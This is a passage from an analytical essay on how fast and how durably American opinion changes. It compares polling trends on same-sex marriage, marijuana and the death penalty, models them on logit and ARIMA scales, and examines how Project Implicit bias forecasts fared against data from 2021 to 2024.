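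Support for same-sex marriage, which has a reputation as the fastest moral change in modern polling, rose only modestly faster than support for interracial marriage over the same range. Going from 27% to 71% took 26 years for same-sex marriage and about 31 for interracial marriage (roughly 1972 to 2003, reading between the polls). Same-sex marriage also gained more points a year on average, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because the interracial series includes long stretches near 0% and 100%, where support has less room to move. Opinion on women's roles moved slightly faster than either before 1994, then stalled for over a decade. Support for same-sex marriage stalled for about five years, then rose at its fastest rate.

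An explanation therefore has to cover why so many adults changed their minds and why they began around 1991. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) tested three possible explanations using interviews with the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Between interviews, 16% to 29% of them changed their answer, mostly towards support. Lee and Mutz compared each person with themselves at an earlier date, so fixed differences between people, such as upbringing, could not produce the results. They found that getting to know gay people, becoming less religious and gaining education each made a person more likely to move towards support. They also found that support had grown about equally among men and women, old and young, and people inside and outside the South.

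People often know a colleague or a nephew for years before learning that he is gay, whereas they usually know someone's race when they meet. Lee and Mutz cite evidence that contact reduces prejudice most when people get to know each other before discovering that they belong to different groups. The share of Americans who said they knew a gay person also rose, from 61% in 1993 to 87% in 2013. When Pew asked people in 2013 why they had changed their minds, about a third said it was because they knew someone gay, according to The Society Pages.

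Contact is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The share of people with a gay acquaintance rose 26 points in those 20 years, about as much as the share answering "not wrong at all", so if a first gay acquaintance were the only cause, almost everyone who gained one would have had to move to full acceptance. Further acquaintances may have mattered too, but the survey can't show that because it asked only whether a person had any. Acceptance may also increase reported contact, because gay people are more likely to come out to friends who seem to be growing more accepting. Education can explain even less of the national trend, because the share of adults over 25 with a degree rose by only 3.3 points between 2008 and 2014.

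The evidence that the media changed attitudes is weaker. Kranjac and Wagmiller point to gay characters in television series such as *Roseanne* and *Friends*, and to Ellen DeGeneres coming out in 1997. These coincided with the change in attitudes, but so did much else in the 1990s, and they say their data cannot show that greater visibility caused the change. They also describe a shift in the public debate from religion and morality to civil rights. Experiments they cite suggest that this framing matters, since appeals that challenged the idea that gay rights are an inherently religious issue increased support for marriage rights.

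### The moral-argument account

In *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change*, the Swedish researchers Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) try to explain why opinion moves faster on some moral questions than on others. They start from the finding that liberals respond mostly to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives respond to these and also to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. The side with the better arguments about harm and fairness should therefore gain ground among both groups, and a larger advantage should bring faster gains. Nautilus reports that these predictions held when the researchers tested them on 74 issues from American surveys between 1972 and 2016.

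In the Institute for Futures Studies' *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, researcher Pontus Strimling applies the idea to gay rights. He says supporters of same-sex marriage argue from fairness, while opponents argue from authority and purity. Opinion changes more slowly on euthanasia and pornography because both sides have powerful arguments.

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) describes how to measure a position's argument advantage. Participants receive a moral question and a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". They tick the arguments that justify their own answer, and then the ones they expect the other side to use. For each argument of a generally accepted kind, the researchers subtract the share who ticked it for one side from the share who ticked it for the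 other. The argument advantage is the average of these differences and lies between −1 and 1.

To turn this into a forecast, they put opinion on a logit scale, where a share y becomes

logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y))

The scale stretches the ends of the range, so a steady drift on it produces slow change near 0% and 100% and faster change in the middle. The model is then

logit(next share) = logit(current share) + c + random change

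c = α + β × argument advantage

The researchers estimate α and β from past trends across many issues. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% to 71% (−0.99 to 0.90 in log-odds), or about 0.07 log-odds a year. Support for interracial marriage rose from 4% to 94% (−3.18 to 2.75), or about 0.09 a year. So support for interracial marriage rose faster in log-odds over its whole history, although support for same-sex marriage gained more percentage points a year.

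Strimling and colleagues tested the method by forecasting 2018 opinion on 63 GSS questions using data available in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. Forecasts that extended each question's past trend beat the assumption of no change. Forecasts based on argument advantage did better still, clearly so when they ran at least four years ahead. In a later experiment with 375 people and nine issues, reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) found that harm and fairness arguments could sway both liberals and conservatives, while the other kinds worked on conservatives, as the theory assumes.

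The researchers measured the arguments after most of the change had happened, which is a problem because people who have watched one side win may find it easier to think of arguments for that side. However, Strimling and colleagues report nearly the same scores from people who agree with an opinion and people who reject it.

The flat years before 1991 are harder to explain. The fairness argument for gay rights was as good in 1973 as in 2003, so it should have moved opinion in the 1970s and 1980s too. The theory assumes that people hear the arguments, and its defenders could reply that few people heard this one until the debate turned to civil rights. That is plausible, but it means the theory can predict the direction of a change, and its speed once under way, much better than when it will start. A designer who wants to set a forgetting rate in advance also needs to know the starting date.

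### What legalisation did

Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states and Washington, D.C., followed before the Supreme Court extended it to the whole country in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015. The different dates allow a comparison that the Court's single ruling on interracial marriage did not. Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues matched about a million responses, collected over 12 years, to respondents' locations and compared the trend in bias before and after each state legalised same-sex marriage (*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, 2019).

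Implicit and explicit anti-gay bias were already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and fell roughly twice as fast afterwards, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* In the 15 states that had passed no such law before the federal ruling, bias rose after the ruling. Eric Hehman, the senior researcher, later told the news site Inverse that he suspected this backlash had since evened out.

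States whose residents were changing their minds quickly were more likely to legalise same-sex marriage, so bias there might have fallen faster even without the law. In a McGill University announcement (2019), Hehman says there is some evidence that the laws changed attitudes, but that the effect may go in both directions. A panel study by Flores and Barclay, *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, provides some support for an effect of the law. As Kranjac and Wagmiller summarise it, people in states that legalised were much more likely to become more accepting than to become less accepting.

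In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck separated what people think from what they believe others think. They first ran an experiment before the *Obergefell* ruling. One group read a made-up expert opinion that the Court would very probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and another read that it very probably would not (Association for Psychological Science, *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*). Readers who expected a favourable ruling became more supportive themselves and also thought others were more supportive.

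The real ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck questioned 1,063 people in five waves before and after it. Participants' belief that other Americans supported same-sex marriage rose, but their own attitudes did not change. The Behavioral Scientist article *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* puts the immediate jump in perceived support at twice the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years, among liberals and conservatives alike. Gallup's polls also found little change in personal support, which was 60% in May 2015, 58% in July, just after the ruling, and 61% the following May.

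These results are compatible with those of Ofosu and colleagues, because Tankard and Paluck followed people for about five months, and a change in perceived norms may take years to alter private opinion. If an AI developer asks people which answers most Americans would find acceptable, a court ruling could shift the responses within weeks, even though no respondent's own values have changed. A learner with a short memory would record that shift as a large moral change.

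### The decline since 2022

Gallup also asks whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share saying yes rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, fell to 64% in 2023, stayed there in 2024 and 2025, and was 62% in May 2026. Support for same-sex marriage has fallen more gradually, from 71% in 2023 to 69% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

The six-point fall in support for same-sex marriage since 2023 only just exceeds the margin of error of about 5.7 points for a difference between two such polls. It is also measured from the highest reading in the series, which was probably high partly by chance. A fairer comparison uses averages of several polls, which were 70.7% for 2021 to 2023 and 67.3% for 2024 to 2026. This drop of 3.3 points is about equal to its margin of error, so the evidence that support has fallen among the whole public is only suggestive.

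The evidence that the rise has stopped is far stronger. If support had kept rising from 2022 at its earlier pace on the logit scale, it would have reached about 77% by 2026. The actual figure is 12 points lower, a gap far larger than sampling error could explain.

The fall in moral acceptance is clearer. Gallup asked only about 750 people each moral question in 2026, giving a margin of error of ±5 points, whereas the cell counts in Gallup (2024) add up to 1,024 people. Even if every poll had the wider margin, the drop from an average of 70% in 2021 and 2022 to 63.5% in the four polls since would exceed the margin of error for that difference, 4.3 points. The drop also began before Gallup handed its interviewing to an outside company in January 2024. But acceptance averaged about 65% from 2017 to 2020, so it has returned to roughly its level before 2021, and part of the apparent reversal may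 be the end of a brief high.

Most of the decline is among Republicans. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that their support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026, and their moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations from 56% to 35%. The 2024 sample included 283 Republicans. With that many respondents, the margin of error on a change between two polls is about 11 points after adjusting for Gallup's weighting, so the 18-point fall in support for marriage is well outside it. Republicans were 28% of that sample, so they alone could account for about five of the six points lost nationally.

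Democrats' support for same-sex marriage is 87%, the same as in 2022. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) described independents' support as relatively stable at 76%. A year later it was 67%, but that drop is at the edge of sampling error. All these party figures are hard to compare over time because people can change party as well as opinion. If supporters of same-sex marriage left the Republican Party and opponents joined it, Republican support would fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Such sorting would not change the national figure, so it cannot explain a national decline.

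Cohort replacement cannot explain a decline either, because it still raises average support. In May 2026, 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. At the replacement rate in the first section's invented town, this 26-point gap adds about 0.4 points a year to the average. Any real decline must therefore come from people changing their minds, and those changes must have lowered support by slightly more than the polls show. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* (2024) predicts that growth will resume in the coming decades if young people remain more supportive. At 0.4 points a year, replacement alone would take about 14 years to bring support back to 71%.

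Support for same-sex marriage has dipped before. The table lists every fall of four points or more since Gallup adopted its present wording.

| Level before the fall | Lowest reading | Back at the old level or above | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (May 2007) | 40% (2008 and 2009) | 53% (May 2011) | 4 years |
| 53% (May 2011) | 48% (December 2011) | 53% (November 2012) | 18 months |
| 67% (May 2018) | 63% (May 2019) | 67% (May 2020) | 2 years |
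| 71% (May 2023) | 65% (May 2026) | Not yet | 3 years so far |

Support fell as much after 2007 as it has recently, and then recovered completely. But that fall came all at once, so an unusually high reading in 2007 could explain it, whereas support has now fallen in three consecutive polls. The present dip in moral acceptance is already the longest in the series, exceeding the one from 2018 to 2021.

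Pew and Gallup found different trends after 2013. In a Pew survey reported by The Advocate, 39% of Americans called homosexuality morally unacceptable, about the same as the 37% in 2013. In Gallup's polls, the share answering "morally wrong" fell from 38% in 2013 to 33% in 2026. The two organisations offer respondents different answers, and Pew moved most of its polling from telephone to web between its two surveys, so neither result refutes the other.

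The decline has several possible explanations. Gallup connects it with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. Arguments about transgender rights may also have affected views of gay people, since acceptance of changing one's gender fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, and from 22% to 5% among Republicans. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, though most of the measures made little progress. A simple reaction against the party in power does not explain the decline well, because Republican support began falling under a Democratic president and kept falling, from 41% to 37%, in the second year of Donald Trump's second term.

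The next few polls can test the moral-argument theory. Strimling and colleagues treat the effects of political events as temporary and the effect of arguments about harm and fairness as constant, which implies that support should recover, including among Republicans. If opinion has instead become part of party identity, Republican support could stay low while the national average levels off or falls further. The polls up to 2026 are consistent with both explanations. If support is still below 71% in May 2027, the dip will have lasted longer than any earlier one in the marriage series.

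## Marijuana and the death penalty: trends that reversed for a decade or more

Earlier dips in support for same-sex marriage lasted four years at most. Two other trends in American opinion have reversed for much longer. Support for legalising marijuana fell for about 12 years after the late 1970s. Support for the death penalty fell for 13 years from 1953, rose for the next 28, and then began falling again.

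### Marijuana: a long rise with a reversal in the middle

Gallup first asked in 1969 whether marijuana should be legal, and the question first appeared in the GSS in 1973. The Gallup figures below come from Pew Research Center's *U.S. public opinion about legalizing marijuana, 1969-2025*. The GSS figures come from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, and from The Cannabist, a news site about marijuana.

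| Phase | Gallup | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the 1970s | 12% (1969) to 28% (1977) | 19% (1973) to nearly 30% (1978) |
| Fall in the 1980s | 28% (1977) to 23% (1985) | nearly 30% (1978) to 16% (1990) |
| Long rise | 25% (1995) to 70% (2023) | 16% (1990) to 61% (2018) |
| Latest change | 70% (2023) to 64% (2025) | |

Support grew by about two points a year in both series during the 1970s, but the series differ over the next decade. In the GSS, support fell by 14 points in 12 years, to little more than half its peak. In Gallup's polls it fell by only five points, probably because Gallup asked the question just once between 1980 and 1995 and missed the lowest years. Gallup found 25% support in both 1980 and 1995, so comparing only those two polls would show no change.

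The fall coincided with the Reagan administration's campaign against drugs and the drug scare of the late 1980s. Support in the GSS reached its lowest point in 1990, six years before states began passing medical marijuana laws, so those laws cannot have started the recovery, though it is sometimes linked to them. In 2006, support was 32%, only slightly above its 1978 level. It then rose by 29 points in 12 years, faster than support for same-sex marriage rose over its whole rise.

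Legalising marijuana does not seem to have changed many minds locally. Gallup found in 2023 that support was the same in states where marijuana was legal and states where it was not. Nationally, support rose from 48% to 58% after Colorado and Washington became the first states to legalise recreational use, but a year later it had fallen to 51%.

Support in Gallup's polls fell from 70% in 2023, the highest reading in the series, to 64% in 2025, which only just exceeds the margin of error for a difference between two such polls. Other figures make a real fall more likely. Morning Consult (2025) found that support slipped from 64% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, in surveys of about 2,000 registered voters with a margin of error of ±2 points. Republicans probably account for most of the drop in Gallup's polls, since their support fell from 55% to 40% in two years, according to Cannabis Business Times'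 *GOP Support for Cannabis Legalization Dwindles to 40% Under Trump*. However, High Times' *Gallup Cannabis Crosstabs 2026* (2026) reports that 47% of adults now think marijuana has a positive effect on most people who use it, up from 43% in 2024. That rise would be surprising if the public were turning against the drug, and it is too early to tell whether a second long reversal has begun.

### The death penalty: down, up and down again

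Gallup asks whether people favour the death penalty for a person convicted of murder. The results from 1953 to 1994 are in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the death penalty for persons convicted of murder*, and the rest are in Gallup's own reports.

| Poll | In favour | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 59% | |
| 1953 | 68% | +0.5 points |
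| 1966 | 42% | −2.0 |
| 1976 | 66% | +2.4 |
| 1994 | 80% | +0.8 |
| 2007 | 69% | −0.8 |
| 2017 | 55% | −1.4 |
| 2026 | 49% | −0.7 |

Support for the death penalty fell by 26 points in the 13 years to 1966, rose by 38 in the next 28 years, and has fallen by 31 in the 32 years since. Gallup's May 1966 poll is its only one in which more people opposed the death penalty than supported it. Support in that poll was probably low partly by chance, because it was 54% a year later. Averaging three polls around each turning point gives a fairer estimate of the swings. Average support was 47% in the mid-1960s, 78% in the early 1990s and 51% from 2024 to 2026, so it rose by about 31 points and then fell by about 26, which is still far more than sampling error could produce.

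Gallup's *Americans Prefer Tempered Crime-Fighting Methods* (2025) attributes the decline in support for the death penalty since at least the early 2000s largely to Democrats, independents and younger generations, particularly millennials. In 2025, 81% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats favoured it.

*U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that the 49% in October 2026 was the first reading below half since 1971. This is weak evidence of a further fall, because Gallup considers it statistically similar to the 52% of a year earlier. The interviews also began the day after a failed execution in Tennessee, according to Angelus News, a Catholic news outlet. Pew's telephone polls also recorded 49% once, in 2016, and then 54% in 2018.

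Web surveys show no recent decline. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents were in favour in July 2026, compared with 60% in 2021 and 65% in 2019. The interview method explains most of the gap between Pew's 66% and Gallup's 49%. In three pairs of nearly simultaneous Pew surveys in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online than by phone. But a constant gap between methods cannot explain why Pew's figure has risen by six points since 2021 while Gallup's has fallen by five. The long decline from 80% is not in doubt, since most of it had happened by 2017, but it is uncertain whether the decline has continued since then.

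### Crime, crime news and punitive opinion

Americans became more punitive on many questions at once, and later less so. *The U.S. public's support for being tough on crime* (Enns 2014) combines 33 survey questions, which pollsters asked a total of 381 times between 1953 and 2010, into one index of punitiveness. The questions cover subjects such as the death penalty, the harshness of the courts and spending on crime. Seven of these measures rose and fell almost together, so the swing was not limited to the death penalty. The share of Americans who would treat violent offenders aged 14 to 17 like adults also fell, from 65% in 2000 to 41% in 2025, according to Gallup.

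Enns's index correlates at 0.82 with the yearly change in the incarceration rate, and the relationship holds after he controls for the crime rate, drug use, inequality and the strength of the Republican Party. He estimates that if punitiveness had stopped rising in the mid-1970s, about 185,000 fewer people would have gone to prison each year. These results concern how opinion affected imprisonment and don't show why opinion changed.

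Crime and news about it are the most likely causes. Enns (2016), in *Explaining the public's punitiveness*, begins with newspaper headlines from January 1964 about crime rising 10% or 15% in a year. *The Racial Politics of Mass Incarceration* (2025) used 176 polls of almost 300,000 people from 1955 to 2014 and found that white punitiveness moved closely with violent crime and homicide. Black Americans also became more punitive in the 1960s and 1970s, and less punitive after 2000. Race-related protests peaked about 25 years before white punitiveness did, which counts against many scholars' view that opinion hardened as a white backlash against the civil rights movement. *Public Responsiveness to Declining Crime Rates* (Enns, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports that opinion also hardened in Britain as crime rose there, a change that is hard to attribute to American racial politics.

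It is far from proven that crime caused these changes in punitiveness. Crime and punitiveness each had one long rise and one long fall over these decades, so a close match between them is much weaker evidence than if they had risen and fallen together several times. Anything else that peaked around 1990 would also match. *The Racial Politics of Mass Incarceration* concedes that the correlation does not establish causation. It also treats racial backlash as the most plausible reason the gap between white and Black punitiveness widened in the 1960s and 1970s.

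The timing also fits poorly with rising crime as the cause. Newspapers were reporting sharp increases in crime by early 1964, yet support for the death penalty fell from 45% in 1965 to 42% in 1966, so it began to rise at least two years after those reports. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Perception and Reality* found that Americans' fear and perceptions of crime have not followed the overall crime rate in most years since the mid-1960s, although concern responded to major shifts in homicide. According to the history website Bunk, the researchers Hans Zeisel and Alec Gallup suggested in 1989 that a general feeling of alienation might lie behind the rise in support for executions.

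A single punitive mood cannot explain the trends in support for both the death penalty and legal marijuana. Support for the death penalty rose from 51% in 1969 to 66% in 1976. If the public had simply become more punitive, support for legalising marijuana should have fallen, but it more than doubled between 1969 and 1977. The two trends moved in opposite directions, as that explanation predicts, only from the late 1970s.

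### What an observer with ten years of data would have concluded

Ten years of polls could have misled a careful observer about either marijuana or the death penalty. Each forecast below comes from a straight line fitted to the Gallup polls available at the time.

| | Marijuana, in 1979 | Death penalty, in 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the previous ten years | 12% (1969), 15% (1972), 16% (1973), 28% (1977), 25% (1979) | 53% (1956), 47% (1957), 53% (1960), 45% (1965), 42% (1966) |
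| Slope of the line | +1.6 points a year | −0.8 points a year |
| Forecast | 53% in 1995 | 36% in 1976 |
| Actual result | 25% in 1995 | 66% in 1976 |

Support had moved by 13 points in one case and 11 in the other, both well beyond sampling error. A significance test would therefore have correctly shown that both changes were real. But such a test cannot show whether a real change will continue, or even last.

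Only one of these observers could have found earlier data. Gallup first asked about marijuana in 1969, but it had already asked about the death penalty, finding 59% in favour in 1936 and 68% in 1953. Someone who looked up those polls in 1966 would have known that support could rise as well as fall.

Later observers could have made the opposite mistakes. In the GSS, support for legal marijuana fell by about 1.2 points a year from 1978 to 1990. At that pace, almost no supporters would have been left by 2004, but support in 2006 was twice its 1990 level. In 1994, the four latest Gallup polls put support for the death penalty at 72%, 79%, 76% and 80%, which looked like a settled consensus just before the long decline began.

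### Swings around a stable level, or one lasting change after another

Someone who knew only the first and last readings of the death-penalty series would reach very different conclusions depending on the starting year.

| First reading | Net change by 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1936 (59%) | −10 points |
| 1953 (68%) | −19 |
| 1966 (42%) | +7 |
| 1971 (49%) | 0 |
| 1994 (80%) | −31 |

Whether a change counts as lasting depends as much on the required duration as on the starting year. Support for the death penalty rose 38 points between 1966 and 1994. Of those points, 27 remained in 2007, 18 in 2013, when support was 60% according to Gallup's *U.S. Death Penalty Support Lowest in More Than 40 Years*, and 7 in 2026. The rise counts as lasting if a change must stay largely intact for ten years, but as a transient swing if it must do so for thirty.

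In GSS data up to 1990, support for legalizing marijuana rose from 19% to nearly 30% and then fell to 16%, which looks like a swing around a stable level of about a fifth of the public. With data up to 2018, the 1980s decline looks like an interruption in a rise that took support far beyond its earlier range. Even after the recent fall, support in the latest Gallup poll is more than twice the 1977 peak.

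Lasting changes also can't be distinguished from temporary ones by whether people changed their minds or younger generations replaced older ones. Support for the death penalty fell by two percentage points a year between 1953 and 1966, and support for legal marijuana rose at the same rate between 1969 and 1977. Both changes were too fast for generational replacement alone to explain, so many adults must have changed their minds, and they could change them back. But most of the growth in approval of interracial marriage since 1991 also came from people changing their minds, and it has not reversed. The current decline in support for the death penalty could last longer than the earlier one if, as Gallup's account suggests, it comes partly from less supportive new generations.

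A simple equation makes the difference between swings and successive lasting changes precise:

support this year − μ = ρ × (support last year − μ) + new influences

Here μ is the long-run level of opinion, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of any departure from μ that remains after a year. If ρ is below 1, opinion fluctuates around μ. If ρ is exactly 1, μ cancels out and opinion has no tendency to return to any particular level, so each shift lasts until another happens to reverse it.

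These possibilities are hard to tell apart when ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.95, half of a departure from the long-run level remains after 13.5 years. Suppose μ for the death penalty is 60%, about the average of Gallup's readings from 1953 to 1995 and close to the 1936 figure. Support of 49% in 2026 would then probably recover to about 55% by 2040, but with ρ = 1 the best forecast would still be 49%. That six-point difference is barely larger than the margin of error on a comparison between two polls, and new influences over 14 years could easily hide it. Ninety years of polling contain only about one and a half complete swings, too few to estimate ρ with any confidence.

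If crime does drive support for the death penalty, both descriptions omit the possibility that people's principles stayed the same. A person might consistently believe that murderers should be executed when murder is common and imprisoned when it is rare. In a public made up of such people, support for the death penalty would rise and fall with the homicide rate without any change in principles. A value learner that recorded only their yes-or-no answers would register a change in values when only the homicide rate had changed.

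## Implicit bias from 2007 to 2024: a decline, a forecast and a reversal

The most detailed record of implicit attitudes comes from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji analyse its American data every few years in a series of papers, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*. Using data up to the end of 2020, they found that bias on several topics had fallen over 14 years, and they forecast when it might disappear. Those forecasts have since been tested against data from 2021 to 2024.

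### How the series works

The series covers attitudes about sexuality, race, skin tone, age, disability and body weight. Respondents take an IAT on one of these topics and report an explicit preference on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. On both measures, a positive score means a preference for the group that American society usually favours (such as straight, white or thin people), and zero is neutral.

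These respondents are unrepresentative of Americans overall. From 2007 to 2024 their average age was 30, 67% were women, 81% were college-educated and only 22% were conservative. However, few visit the site out of personal interest, and about 76% come because of an assignment for school or work.

Because the mix of visitors changes over time, Charlesworth and Banaji reweight the data. Suppose liberals make up half of all respondents over the whole period but 60% of those in one year. Each liberal's score that year then gets a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and everyone else's gets 50/40, or 1.25. The researchers adjust for gender, race, education, age and politics this way before calculating monthly averages. The weights match each year's respondents to the website's long-run mix of visitors, so the monthly averages are comparable with each other but don't represent the American population.

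### Fourteen years of decline

The IAT scores below come from a smoothed trend line that leaves out seasonal variation and monthly noise.

| Topic | Implicit bias in 2007 | End of 2020 | Change in implicit bias | Change in explicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.33 | 0.12 | −65% | −75% |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.24 | −26% | −98% |
| Skin tone | 0.33 | 0.24 | −25% | −79% |
| Age | 0.45 | 0.41 | −8% | −22% |
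| Disability | 0.50 | 0.49 | −2% | −37% |
| Body weight | 0.47 (2010) | 0.47 | −1% | −31% |

Explicit bias fell substantially on all six topics, but implicit bias did so on only three. Even that surprised many psychologists, who had thought implicit attitudes changed very slowly. Implicit bias on sexuality fell from 0.34 to 0.03 among respondents under 20, but only from 0.35 to 0.24 among those over 40.

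The decline had interruptions. Implicit racial bias rose by 0.03 between April 2016 and April 2017, returning it to its 2014 level. Around the same time, implicit bias rose by 0.04 on skin tone, 0.03 on body weight and 0.05 on disability. These increases lasted 7 to 15 months, and then bias began falling again. Implicit bias on sexuality fell throughout.

Charlesworth and Banaji suggest that Donald Trump's first presidential campaign contributed to the increases, because he had publicly insulted people on the topics where bias rose. On race, the increase was about four times as large among conservatives as among liberals. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after noticing the increases, so the explanation needs an independent test.

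### How the forecasts work

The forecasts come from ARIMA models (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average), which are common in economics. An ARIMA model predicts a series entirely from its own past, using some combination of these parts:

- Differencing, which means modelling the change from one month to the next instead of the level itself.
- Autoregressive terms, which carry over part of the previous months' values or changes.
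- Moving-average terms, which carry over part of the previous months' surprises, a surprise being the gap between a forecast and the actual result.
- Seasonal terms, for patterns that repeat each year.
- A drift, which is a constant amount of change per month.

Software chooses the combination that best fits the past data. One of the simplest versions is

bias this month = bias last month + this month's surprise − θ × last month's surprise

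Here θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of each surprise that disappears after a month. The rest is permanent. The best forecast for next month is this month's bias minus θ times this month's surprise. Since the surprise is the new observation minus the old forecast, this works out as

new forecast = θ × old forecast + (1 − θ) × new observation

This is the updating rule from the first section, with θ as the forgetting factor λ. If most surprises are temporary, θ is high and the forecaster should forget slowly. For explicit attitudes to disability, the software selected this model with a drift added.

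The chosen model for implicit sexuality bias also included a downward drift. Sexuality bias was the only implicit bias forecast to keep falling rapidly. If past trends continued, it would reach zero in about October 2027, with a 95% interval from mid-2022 to mid-2047. The model for implicit racial bias had no drift, so its central forecast was almost flat and would not reach zero within 200 years. Only the most optimistic edge of its interval reached zero in about 15 years.

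Charlesworth and Banaji had already tested an earlier set of forecasts, based on data up to 2016, which proved too pessimistic. The models predicted that from 2017 to 2020 implicit sexuality bias would fall by 21% and implicit racial bias would barely change. Sexuality bias actually fell by 27% and racial bias by 17%.

### What happened from 2021 to 2024

*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), a draft working paper, added 2.5 million respondents and a test on transgender identity that began in 2020. The table shows the trend at the start and end of the four years. The percentages are calculated from unrounded scores.

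| Topic | Implicit, forecast | Implicit, observed | Explicit, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.10 to 0.06 (−44%) | 0.11 to 0.12 (+9%) | 0.08 to 0.08 (+10%) |
| Race | 0.23 to 0.21 (−7%) | 0.23 to 0.25 (+6%) | −0.04 to −0.01 (+79%) |
| Skin tone | 0.25 to 0.25 (almost 0%) | 0.25 to 0.28 (+13%) | 0.04 to 0.09 (+108%) |
| Age | 0.41 to 0.41 (−1%) | 0.43 to 0.44 (+4%) | 0.35 to 0.36 (+3%) |
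| Disability | 0.50 to 0.50 (almost 0%) | 0.50 to 0.52 (+5%) | 0.30 to 0.32 (+9%) |
| Body weight | 0.46 to 0.46 (almost 0%) | 0.46 to 0.48 (+4%) | 0.58 to 0.65 (+11%) |
| Transgender identity | Not enough earlier data | 0.12 to 0.13 (+13%) | 0.41 to 0.48 (+16%) |

Percentages exaggerate changes that start close to zero. The 108% rise in explicit skin-tone bias is 0.05 points on a scale from −3 to +3, equivalent to one respondent in 20 moving one step. The skin-tone test also changed in 2023, which left a much smaller sample for the comparison. The paper reports a 79% increase in explicit racial bias against Black people, but the average respondent went from very slightly preferring Black people to being almost exactly neutral.

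Implicit sexuality bias rose by 0.01 after falling by 0.22 over the previous 14 years. The evidence that the decline stopped is much stronger than the evidence that bias rose. With about 6,500 respondents a month, the margin of sampling error is roughly ±0.012 for a monthly average and much less for a yearly one. But a slight change in who visits the site could move the average by 0.01 in a way that reweighting cannot correct. The choice of weights can shift the level even more. The 2022 paper puts implicit sexuality bias at 0.33 at the start of 2007, while the 2026 paper, which weights respondents to a slightly different mix, puts it at 0.31.

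### Whether the forecasts failed

The models forecast reasonably well by the usual standards. For implicit sexuality bias, 96% of the months from 2021 to 2024 fell inside the 95% forecast interval, though only 63% fell inside the 80% interval. Charlesworth and colleagues write that most of the trends fell outside the 80% intervals, but by their own figures this is true only of implicit age bias. Averaged over the 12 series with forecasts, 82% of months fell inside the 80% interval and 97.5% inside the 95% interval, close to the expected 80% and 95%.

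The new forecasts were also no less accurate overall than the earlier ones. A standard measure divides a forecast's average error by the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. Across the same 12 series, this ratio averaged 1.15 for 2017 to 2020 and 1.05 for 2021 to 2024. Both sets of forecasts did slightly worse than the naive one, but the earlier forecasts mostly overestimated future bias and the new ones underestimated it.

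All 12 series ended above their central forecasts. If each were equally likely to end above or below, and the series were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. They are not independent, because the same social events or changes in the site's visitors can affect all of them, but their shared direction is still better evidence that something changed than the rise in any one series.

The increases around 2016 were larger on several topics than those after 2020. Implicit disability bias, for example, rose by 0.05 in about a year around 2016, compared with 0.02 over the four years after 2020. The more recent increases have lasted longer and spread to every topic.

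The additional data also changed how the software modelled some of the trends. With data up to 2020, it modelled implicit attitudes on disability and body weight as fluctuating around a fixed level, but with data up to 2024 it modelled them as having no fixed level to return to. As discussed in the previous section, the occasional polls on the death penalty over 90 years were too few to show whether attitudes return to a fixed level. Monthly data can produce an answer, but in this case the answer reversed when four more years were added.

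### Conservatives and young people

Conservatives and liberals differed widely on sexuality. Conservatives' implicit bias rose from 0.33 to 0.39 between 2021 and 2024, and their explicit bias rose from 0.82 to 1.11. Liberals' implicit scores stayed slightly below zero, while their explicit scores moved further toward a preference for gay people. Conservatives' explicit bias had fallen by 0.62 points between 2007 and 2020, so the rise of 0.29 reversed nearly half of that in four years. This is the clearest reversal in the data, and it is consistent with the fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls. Only 19% of the people who took the sexuality test were conservative. A sample with twice that share of conservatives would have shown roughly twice the average rise in implicit bias, so the website's figures may understate the national change.

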